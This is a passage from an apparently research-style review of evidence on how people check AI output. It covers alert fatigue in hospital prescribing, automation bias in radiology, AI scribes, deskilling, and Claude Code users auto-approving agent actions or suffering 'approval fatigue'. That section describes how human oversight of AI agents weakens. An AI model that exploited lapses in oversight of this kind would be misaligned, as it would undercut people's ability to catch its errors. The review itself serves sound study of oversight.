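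People may also contribute less when they only suspect that others are using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, barred some participants from using AI and told them that the ban did not cover everyone in their group. These participants gave an average of 7.39 of their 20 tokens to a common pot, compared with 9.53 when the ban covered everyone. In a second game, the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, much as the quality of a team's review can depend on its least careful member. Participants put in 10.4 of a possible 20 hours, compared with 12.62 when the ban covered everyone. They also felt more distant from people who might be using AI.

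These were one-off games played for small sums, and nobody reviewed anything. Still, they suggest that non-users could check work less carefully because they see less reason to make an effort, even if they don't defer to the AI user.

Even a willing and confident non-user may not stay independent for long. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) found in two randomised experiments that exposure to AI changed how teammates talked to one another, what they paid attention to and how they understood the task. If a non-user discusses a draft with an AI user before judging it, the two could start to miss the same errors.

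### Experiments that score right answers

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams a decision with one correct answer, which members could find only by pooling facts that each held separately. Teams whose shared AI assistant had all the facts chose correctly more often than teams without AI. Teams whose assistant had only some of the facts did no better than teams without AI, partly because they mistrusted it and made poor use of what it told them. Natali et al. (2026) used logic puzzles and a simulated AI to measure how far wrong advice misled people. They report that groups relied on the AI less than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging for team checking in general. But neither study tested teams in which only one member had AI, since Zercher's teams shared an assistant and the puzzle experiment compared individuals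 with groups.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute pilot with twelve researchers in three teams. One participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". One hypothesis in the paper is that private conversations with AI make it harder for a team to evaluate its work together.

None of these experiments gave AI to only some members of a team and counted the errors the team caught. They also did not measure how often people abandon a correct objection because the colleague they are challenging has AI. No published experiment appears to have done either.

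### The missing experiment

In a good test, researchers would randomly assign each author-reviewer pair to have AI for both people, only the author, only the reviewer or neither. Each pair would work on drafts that come with source records, such as a clinical note and the recording of the visit. The researchers would plant errors in the drafts, including invented details, omissions and ordinary human slips. They would test the AI tool beforehand to learn which errors it tends to catch and which it misses.

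The author and the reviewer would first mark errors in the same draft separately, because researchers can tell whether two people miss the same errors only if both have had a chance to find them. In ordinary review, the reviewer sees only the errors the author has left in. The pair would then discuss the draft and agree on a final version. Researchers would use the separate marks to calculate each person's miss rate and how much their misses overlap, and the errors left in the final version to calculate the pair's miss rate.

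Comparing the two stages would also measure deference. For example, a reviewer might privately mark a dose as wrong, but the dose is still wrong in the final version. If reviewers drop more of these correct objections when the author has AI than when the author does not, they are probably deferring to the AI user. The researchers would also need to count dropped false alarms, because a good reviewer should drop a mistaken objection. A log of who opened the source records would show how much people verified.

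Two additions would bring the experiment closer to ordinary work. Researchers could tell only half the reviewers whether the author had AI, which would show whether disclosure helps. They could also ask everyone beforehand whether they wanted the tool, then assign it at random regardless of their answers. This would show whether reluctant users and people who go without AI by choice behave differently from the rest.

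If a teammate without AI provides an independent check, pairs with one AI user should let through fewer of the errors that the tool misses than pairs with two. If having different tools undermines review, non-users should miss more errors in AI-written drafts than in human-written drafts with the same errors, or should find them but drop their objections.

The experiment would have to be large. In the invented example above, a pair of AI users misses 5.5% of errors and a mixed pair misses 3.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,200 planted errors in each arrangement. At ten errors per pair, that means at least 120 pairs per arrangement, or about 480 in all, compared with 60 in the Shanghai experiment. They would need even more if some pairs were better at checking than others.

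## What do clinical alerts show about attention under repeated exposure?

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, but people at work may check the same kind of output for years. Some of the largest records of how this affects attention come from hospitals, where prescribing software has logged millions of warnings and how doctors responded. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than AI models, and everyone who prescribes receives them. But some colleagues receive far more than others, and several people handle each order after a warning appears. The logs show how people respond to repeated warnings, but they are only indirect evidence about teams that mix heavy and light users of AI.

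### From the order to the bedside

A doctor in San Francisco meant to order one antibiotic pill for a 16-year-old boy, but an input error changed the order to 38.5 pills. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) explains that the software had alerts for such errors, but clinicians often overrode them because so many were trivial. The doctor confirmed the order. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts. The habit therefore seems to have spread among staff.

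The order then went to a pharmacist, because no order at that hospital goes straight from a doctor to a nurse (*The Pharmacist*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*). The pharmacist approved it. The nurse thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills (The World, *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office*, 2016). The boy swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

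The scan reassured the nurse but did not verify the dose, because it compared the pills with an order that was wrong. The table shows who can still catch a wrong dose at each step. The last column is an inference from how such systems usually work.

| Step | Who can still catch the error | What they can compare the dose with |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Prescriber | What they meant to order, and the patient's record |
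| Warning | Prescriber, if they read it | The usual dose |
| Override | Prescriber, if they have to give a reason | Their own reason for going ahead |
| Pharmacist check | Pharmacist | The usual dose, the record and any reason the prescriber gave |
| Administration | Nurse | Doses they have given before, and the patient in front of them |
| Afterwards | Patient or family | How the patient normally is |

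*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) discusses another case, in which a man should have left hospital with one daily dose of the epilepsy drug phenytoin. The prescribing software's default was three doses a day. The resident who wrote the prescription did not notice this and overrode the alert about the high dose. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a similar alert, and the community pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it. The error went unnoticed until two days later, when the man's mother saw that he was having trouble walking and contacted the doctors.

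Some people who notice an error cannot correct it. *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay* describes a French hospital where pharmacists must warn the doctor about a problem but generally cannot change the prescription, and where nurses should give drugs exactly as prescribed. A pharmacist's objection in that hospital therefore helps only if the doctor acts on it.

### Overload or desensitisation?

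Alert fatigue has two main explanations, which call for different remedies. The overload explanation is that people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss useful warnings among the useless ones. If so, hospitals should cut the useless alerts or simplify the work. The desensitisation explanation is that people respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it, even if they have time to read it. In that case, it might help to retire old alerts or change how they look.

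Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both accounts in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The data included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

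To test the overload account, the researchers compared clinicians by amount of work, complexity of work, and number of repeated alerts. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits, and its complexity mainly by the number of alerts per visit and how many conditions the patients had. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. The researchers used repeats as a proxy for useless alerts because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. Repeats made up about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug warnings.

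Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders, for example, would accept about 14% with one more per visit. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% reduction. Acceptance did not vary with the number of visits. These results support the overload account, but the problem seems to be the number of reminders within a visit rather than the number of visits in a year. A higher share of repeats was also associated with lower acceptance of drug warnings, but much more weakly, because clinicians already accepted almost none of them.

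To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians were getting used to the reminders, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Acceptance followed this pattern for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and the likely reason is that patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

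The result on repeats is hard to interpret because dismissing reminders may cause repeats, as well as the other way round. A clinician who gives the vaccine presumably stops the reminder, while one who dismisses it will see it again at the next visit. Six reminders are also weak evidence against desensitisation, especially among people who already received thousands a year. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

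Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million medication alerts at a Korean hospital during the first 18 months of a new records system. The alerts appeared as a line of text beneath the order and did not interrupt the doctor. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate began to rise around month 12, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

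The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts, with a difference of about 3.3 points between the quarter with the most alerts and the quarter with the fewest. The published confidence intervals are far too narrow for a comparison of 993 people, probably because the analysis treated every alert as a separate observation. The 3.3-point gap would probably remain in a more cautious analysis, but the differences between trainees, fellows and senior faculty probably would not, since they were all about half a point or less.

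A rise after a year fits desensitisation better than Ancker's results do, and six months of data could easily miss it. But the hospital had no comparison group, and a change in the alert rules could also have caused the rise, although Cha and colleagues knew of no major change. Clinicians may stay attentive to rarer alerts for longer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers that some patients break down slowly because of their genes. Clinicians overrode 40% of the warnings in both 2020 and 2024, with slightly lower rates in between.

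### Which colleagues override most?

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, found that senior doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts than junior doctors in the emergency department of the same Korean hospital, over the same 18 months. One might expect the opposite, since senior doctors already know much of what the alerts tell them. Residents overrode 64.2% of alerts, fellows 61.1% and senior faculty 55.9%. The order remained the same after adjustment for specialty, the severity of the patient's condition and the type of alert and drug.

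The groups also received very different numbers of alerts: about 261 per resident, 53 per fellow and 17 per faculty member, calculated from the published counts. Residents may have overridden more because they saw more, but Yoo and colleagues did not test this. Residents may also have been entering orders that someone senior had already decided on, in which case the choice to override was only partly theirs.

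For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) sent observers to watch doctors and nurses prescribe on three cardiology wards in London. On ward rounds, senior doctors generally made the decisions and junior staff typed them in, so the person who had made the decision often never saw the alert. Baysari found the same thing in earlier research, and adds that alerts did not lead to later discussions between senior doctors and residents.

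The abstract of the London study reports that prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts, but the study's tables list 119 alerts and 77 overrides, which is 65%. Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. The difference was largest for a prompt to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode it 14 times out of 15 on rounds, when they had no time to fill in the form, and 6 times out of 19 otherwise. A high override rate may therefore reflect when someone has to do the work as much as how careful they are.

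One of the London doctors described reaching the point where "you are clicking without sometimes looking". This doctor had once entered a whole stack of drugs and failed to press the override button for one of them, a potassium replacement, which the patient then did not get. (Programmers who must approve a coding agent's every action may develop a similar habit.)

The clearest link between alert volume and overriding comes from a Boston study, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014). It covered 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for people with poor kidney function. Of the 584 prescribers who received them, 40 had more than twenty each over three years. These 40 received almost half the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average.

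Colleagues may override warnings at different rates partly because their patients differ. In the painkiller study, emergency clinicians overrode 4% of warnings, while family and internal medicine clinicians overrode 52%. But clinicians overrode 60% of warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before, and about 4% (calculated by subtraction) when the patient had not. Family doctors presumably renew more prescriptions that patients already tolerate, so much of the gap between specialties may have little to do with vigilance. Recent comparisons like this one are between specialties, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare individual colleagues who treat similar patients.

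### Justified and unjustified overrides

Doctors are right to override many alerts, since the patient may have taken the drug safely for years or the doctor may plan to monitor the risk. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, experts used patients' records to judge whether overrides were justified. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and the experts considered 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate.

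| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Age-related risk | 14.3–57% |

The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether clinicians are right to override alerts. In one intensive care study in the review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and experts agreed with 87.5% of those decisions. The prescribers in Cho's study had a lower override rate, 78.2%, but experts agreed with only 29.4% of their overrides.

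Inappropriate overrides appear to be dangerous. Patients in that intensive care study had 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. However, only five of the 23 studies measured harm.

Cho's results also show that two groups can have similar shares of justified overrides but catch different shares of errors. Among prescribers with more than twenty alerts, the 25 who overrode the most ignored 95.0% of them, and experts judged 28.4% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The rest ignored 78.9%, and 31.6% of their examined overrides were appropriate. If all the accepted alerts were worth accepting, the heaviest overriders missed about 93% of the alerts they should have accepted, and the others missed about 72%. This is a rough calculation from small samples, but it suggests that the heaviest overriders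 were not simply better at spotting useless alerts.

Counts of accepted alerts can also overstate how often doctors heed them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors who dropped an order after an alert later placed the same order again. The study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, but a simpler log would record the alert as accepted.

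### What the next person inherits

People who place more orders see more alerts, so a team's attention may be weakest among the people who do most of its work. The Boston and Korean figures support this, but Ancker's team found no link with the number of visits, and they cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Overrides may depend instead on how many alerts arrive at once and how many of them are useless. In a study they cite of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that came at the same time.

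Even if alert volume doesn't affect anyone's vigilance, the people who receive the most alerts have the most influence on the overall override rate. Residents in the Korean emergency department received 90% of the alerts and senior faculty received less than 2%, so the faculty's lower override rate could do little to reduce the department's overall rate. Similarly, if a heavy AI user produces most of a team's work, the team will depend mainly on how well that person checks it, unless reviewers catch what they miss. This is an inference, as none of these studies involved AI users.

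Reviewers may also assume that the prescriber read the warning and had a good reason to proceed. This is plausible given the social loafing that Cymek found in shared monitoring, and it is consistent with both overdose cases. But the override studies cited here measured only what happened at the alert and did not examine what pharmacists and nurses later believed about it.

The information pharmacists receive is easier to measure, and there is often little of it. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined whether the reasons prescribers entered for overriding alerts at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres would help the pharmacist verifying the order. According to PSNet's 2011 summary, 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. A pharmacist who sees an override without a justification cannot tell whether the prescriber considered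 the alert or dismissed it by reflex, and may have to ask the prescriber by phone or by a message in the record.

Pharmacists get alert fatigue too. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts, and 86% even after the hospital removed irrelevant ones. If a pharmacist's software applies the same rules as the doctor's, both may dismiss the same warnings and miss the same errors, much as Skitka's crews did with their shared aid.

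At University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, when a doctor overrides a warning about a very severe drug interaction, a clinical pharmacist reads the doctor's reason. If the risk looks real, the pharmacist writes a recommendation in the patient's record. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, the pharmacist also phones the doctor if the danger could be severe. The service takes half of one full-time post and runs every day except Sunday. Because the override triggers the check, the hospital doesn't have to assume that the doctor heeded the alert.

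### Filtering alerts with AI

Hospitals still produce large numbers of alerts that clinicians ignore. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. When clinicians override nearly every alert, someone checking their decisions later can learn almost nothing from an override.

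Machine learning could remove some useless alerts by taking account of the individual patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which uses a commercial system called MedAware. It produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software. Its alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescription changes, presumably as a proportion of alerts. In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so MedAware does more than filter the existing software's alerts. These are success stories told by health-care leaders, and they do not compare colleagues who receive many alerts with those who receive few.

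Other filters are at an earlier stage. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes a prototype called HELIOT, which reads doctors' written descriptions of past reactions and checks whether the patient has since tolerated the drug. It outperformed rule-based alerts, but the test used synthetic patients.

If developers train such a filter to suppress whatever doctors usually override, it will learn their unjustified overrides along with the justified ones, and the doctors who place the most orders will have the most influence on what everyone else sees. A pharmacist or nurse who rarely sees an alert could also take its absence to mean that an order is safe, as Skitka's students seem to have trusted their aid when it gave no warning. The Sheba and Boston figures cover only the alerts that appeared, so they don't show how many dangerous orders went through without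 one.

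## Do heavy and light users check AI output differently?

Heavy and light users seem to check AI output differently, but there is little evidence on who catches more errors. Hospital alert systems record each warning and the response to it. But with most AI output, a person who reads a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave the same trace as someone who never read it. Researchers therefore use indirect signs, such as how often people interrupt an AI agent or how long they spend editing a draft. Experiments with planted mistakes come closer to measuring what people catch, but they mostly compare people by professional experience, not by how much they use AI.

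### Approving each step or watching the run

The clearest differences come from Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and published the results in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

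The people who give the agent more freedom also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they have changed how they supervise it. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong.

Users who stop approving each action may lose less oversight than it seems. Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve, much as clinicians do with alerts. Most of the actions may well have been fine, so the 93% doesn't show how many bad ones users approved.

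Monitoring works only if the user notices the problem. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. A user who gets used to being asked could start to assume that all is well when no question comes, and so make omission errors.

The rise in interruptions does not show that experienced users catch more errors, because users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. They also interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), because they already had enough help (7%), or because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). If the 32% share were the same for new and experienced users, new users would have supplied context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%.

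Nobody counted how many turns contained an error. Suppose that 3% of new users' turns and 10% of experienced users' turns contained a serious mistake, because experienced users set harder tasks. Even if every interruption caught a mistake, new users would miss 47% of the mistakes and experienced users 71%. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate how experienced users could interrupt more often and still miss a larger share of mistakes. Users can also catch mistakes after a turn ends, by running tests or reading the changed code, which the interruption rate doesn't measure.

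The comparison between new and experienced users has other problems. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people discovering the setting. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety.

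### Knowing the task is different from using the tool

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates expertise from heavy use. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

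Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to achieve their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. These figures compare sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users from the same broad occupation group. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without having produced any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

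Experts also delegated more work per instruction. Each instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Delegating a lot of work at once is therefore not a reliable sign of carelessness.

However, the link between expertise and success is partly circular. The model rated expertise partly on what users asked Claude to verify and on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people who check well are more likely to count as experts. Experts may also ask for tests more often, which would give their sessions more evidence of verified success. Code can pass its tests and still have faults they don't cover, and Anthropic did not follow the code after the session ended.

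Still, the result suggests that a team should worry most about heavy users working outside their expertise, and it could not identify them from usage records alone.

### Editing AI-drafted notes

Medical notes allow a comparison that the coding studies lack, because the same clinician often writes some notes with AI and some without. Kashiouris and colleagues compared editing times for 164 clinicians in their emergency network. The median was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 for ordinary ones. The typical difference for an individual clinician was about ten seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from a minute less to a minute and a half more for AI-assisted notes.

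Revision time ran from the first draft, whoever or whatever had produced it, until the clinician signed the note. Clinicians spent about as long revising AI drafts as revising their own, so on the whole they did not approve AI drafts without review. AI-assisted notes were also about half as likely to contain text copied from earlier notes (9.4% against 18.3%), which reduces one common way for old mistakes to spread.

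But editing time doesn't show how many errors a clinician caught. A clinician could spend 19 minutes improving the wording and overlook an invented symptom. Kashiouris and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the notes or report whether frequent users of the scribe edited differently from occasional ones.

A larger study from Sweden offers some evidence on whether people edit less as they get used to a scribe. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) examined notes by 1,295 clinicians at a large healthcare provider. In the notes that clinicians edited, the median time from first to last change was 93 seconds. It barely differed between users' first two months (84.0 seconds) and afterwards (84.5 seconds).

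A further 138,196 notes had no recorded edits, which is 37% of all notes by the published counts, although the paper reports about 42%. The share was steady, at 42.4% in the first two months and 41.2% later. It should have risen if clinicians were learning to accept whatever the scribe wrote. However, users had about five hours of training, so their habits may have formed before the measurements began. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, but an analyst with no ties to the company ran the statistics.

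Clinicians may still have read the unedited notes. Conversations with users suggested that some clinicians accepted the draft unchanged, some moved it into the health record and edited it there, and others abandoned it and wrote their own. The software requires a review period before a clinician can transfer a note, but it does not ensure that the clinician reads the note. Sanmark and colleagues could not tell how common each pattern was.

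The 93-second figure is also a poor measure of checking because it leaves out any reading before the first change. A doctor who reads for three minutes and then corrects one dose might be recorded as spending only a few seconds. The American study timed the whole period the note was open for active editing, so the gap between 93 seconds and 19 minutes does not mean American doctors are more careful.

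British GPs vary widely in how often they say they correct notes written by AI scribes. Of the 141 scribe users Blease and colleagues surveyed, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. About 41% said they corrected nearly every note, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Most considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 20 of the 141 rated them significant to critical.

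The tool probably explains little of this variation, since 86% of these GPs used the same product. Their patients may explain more, because GPs reported more errors when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complex history, and when the consultation was not in English. A light user who saves the scribe for simple consultations would see fewer errors than a heavy user who records everything, even if both check equally well. The survey also relied on GPs' own reports, so it cannot show whether a GP who reported few errors had accurate notes or missed the mistakes in them.

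### Who follows a wrong suggestion?

Experiments can show whether people accept wrong AI suggestions, because the researchers know which ones are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

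| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it had only five people, too few for a precise estimate. Everyone saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the figures of around 80% don't measure unaided accuracy. Part of the drop could be because the wrongly labelled images were harder to read.

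Other small experiments show a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that misleading output nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on cancer cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation did not change much.

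A much larger study seems to contradict these results. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a real AI model. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 possible findings. AI reduced some radiologists' average error by up to 1.4 points and increased others' by up to 1.3. Neither years of practice nor experience with AI tools predicted who would gain, and accuracy without AI predicted it poorly.

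Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues averaged over all the cases, and the AI was rarely far off. Its prediction was within 20 points of the truth in 176,130 of the readings they analysed, and in those it reduced the radiologists' own error by 0.7 points. It was wrong by more than 80 points in only 371 readings, where it increased their error by almost 17 points. Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, made nearly a third of the suggestions wrong and reported those cases separately.

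Based on Dratsch's percentages, the overall advantage of experience depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, inexperienced readers would be right 62% of the time overall and very experienced readers 71%. If 1% are wrong, the figures would be 79% and 82%, nearly the same gap as with a tool that never fails. Experience could therefore make a large difference when the AI is wrong but have almost no visible effect on average performance when errors are rare.

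This reconciliation is plausible but untested, because Yu and colleagues did not report whether experienced radiologists handled the AI's worst predictions better. It suggests that a hospital should not choose its reviewers by their average accuracy with AI, because reviewers are most useful in the rare cases where the tool fails, and these hardly affect the average.

None of these experiments compared heavy and light users directly. Yu's team recorded only whether a radiologist had experience with AI tools, and the others compared levels of professional experience. Professional experience may be linked to how much people use AI, though. In the ChatGPT records described earlier, early-career workers sent more messages than their colleagues, so in some workplaces the heaviest users may also be the people most easily misled by wrong output.

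AI can also mislead people when it flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The test set contained far more AI errors than real screening would, so the size of the drop may be different in practice.

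People trained in AI literacy can still be misled by AI errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through cases with help from a language model. Those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

In another experiment covered by the review, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A non-user who distrusts AI could therefore still accept an AI's wrong answer if a respected colleague passes it on as their own.

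### Does heavy use weaken unaided checking?

If heavy users lose the ability to check without AI, a colleague who has kept it becomes more valuable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study that Budzyń and colleagues published in a Lancet journal the same year. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of 28 years' experience. It included only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

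The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The patients in the two periods differed, but one difference should have raised detection slightly: the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Zhou's more serious concerns are that the paper does not make clear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI, and does not report how long doctors spent looking. The detection of advanced adenomas did not change, and the doctors found eight cancers in the later period, compared with six in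 the earlier one.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have searched less thoroughly after getting used to a tool that helped them search. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the researchers did not measure how the doctors searched. The study was too small to compare individual doctors, so it doesn't show whether the heaviest AI users declined most.

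A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on work by Okumura and colleagues, describes more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better at unaided detection after the AI was introduced, while those below 25% neither improved significantly nor got worse. Three years is a better test of lasting skill loss than three months, but this study was also observational, came from one centre, and included developers of the AI system among its researchers.

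Doctors generally find more adenomas when they use AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. Any loss of unaided skill would therefore matter mainly when the tool is unavailable or misses something, or when a heavy user has to review work without it.

Beginners face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings linked the lower scores to engineers who delegated the work to the AI. Those who engaged with the material while using AI tended to keep what they learned.

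The engineers chose how to use the AI, so the difference between those who delegated and those who engaged could partly reflect ability or interest. The trial measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost existing skills. Its quiz also differed from reviewing a colleague's code, although someone who doesn't understand a library will struggle to spot its misuse.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), another randomised experiment, found the opposite effect on learning. Students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. Access to AI also led more students to break the rules during the first test, but excluding rule-breakers reduced the gain without eliminating it. The students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who used it to generate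 text lost their advantage once they no longer had access.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a similar difference in a set of trials with 1,222 participants. AI improved people's immediate performance and worsened their later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This may be only because weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help.

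How people use AI may therefore matter more than how much they use it. If two colleagues send the same number of messages, but one asks for explanations and the other for finished answers, only the first might become a better reviewer. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because people generally chose how they used the tool.

### Rejecting output that is correct

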